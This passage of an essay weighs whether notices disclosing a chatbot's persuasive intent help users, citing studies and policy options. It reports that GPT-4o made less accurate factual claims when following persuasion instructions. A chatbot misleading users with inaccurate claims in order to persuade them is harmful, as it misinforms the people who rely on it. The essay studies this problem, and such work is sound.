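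Suspicion of a persuasive chatbot is sometimes justified. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took their chatbot's instructions from an earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues. In that study, 62 per cent of GPT-4o's factual claims were accurate when it followed those instructions, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. People who believe a little less of what such a chatbot says may be better informed. But an intent disclosure doesn't tell them which claims are wrong, and they can't check every claim during a short chat.

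To tell whether a notice improves judgment, researchers would have to test it on accurate chatbots as well as misleading ones, as Xiao and Benbasat did with product recommenders. Neither the policy experiment nor the bookshop study made this comparison. A notice that halves the influence of every chatbot would help protect people from misleading ones, but it would also halve the benefit they get from accurate ones.

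If only assistants with something to promote had to carry a notice, users might learn to trust assistants without one, and honest assistants could benefit. Users would have to realize when the notice was missing, though, and people often overlook missing information. The rule would also need reliable enforcement, because otherwise a dishonest shop could leave out the notice and benefit from the same trust.
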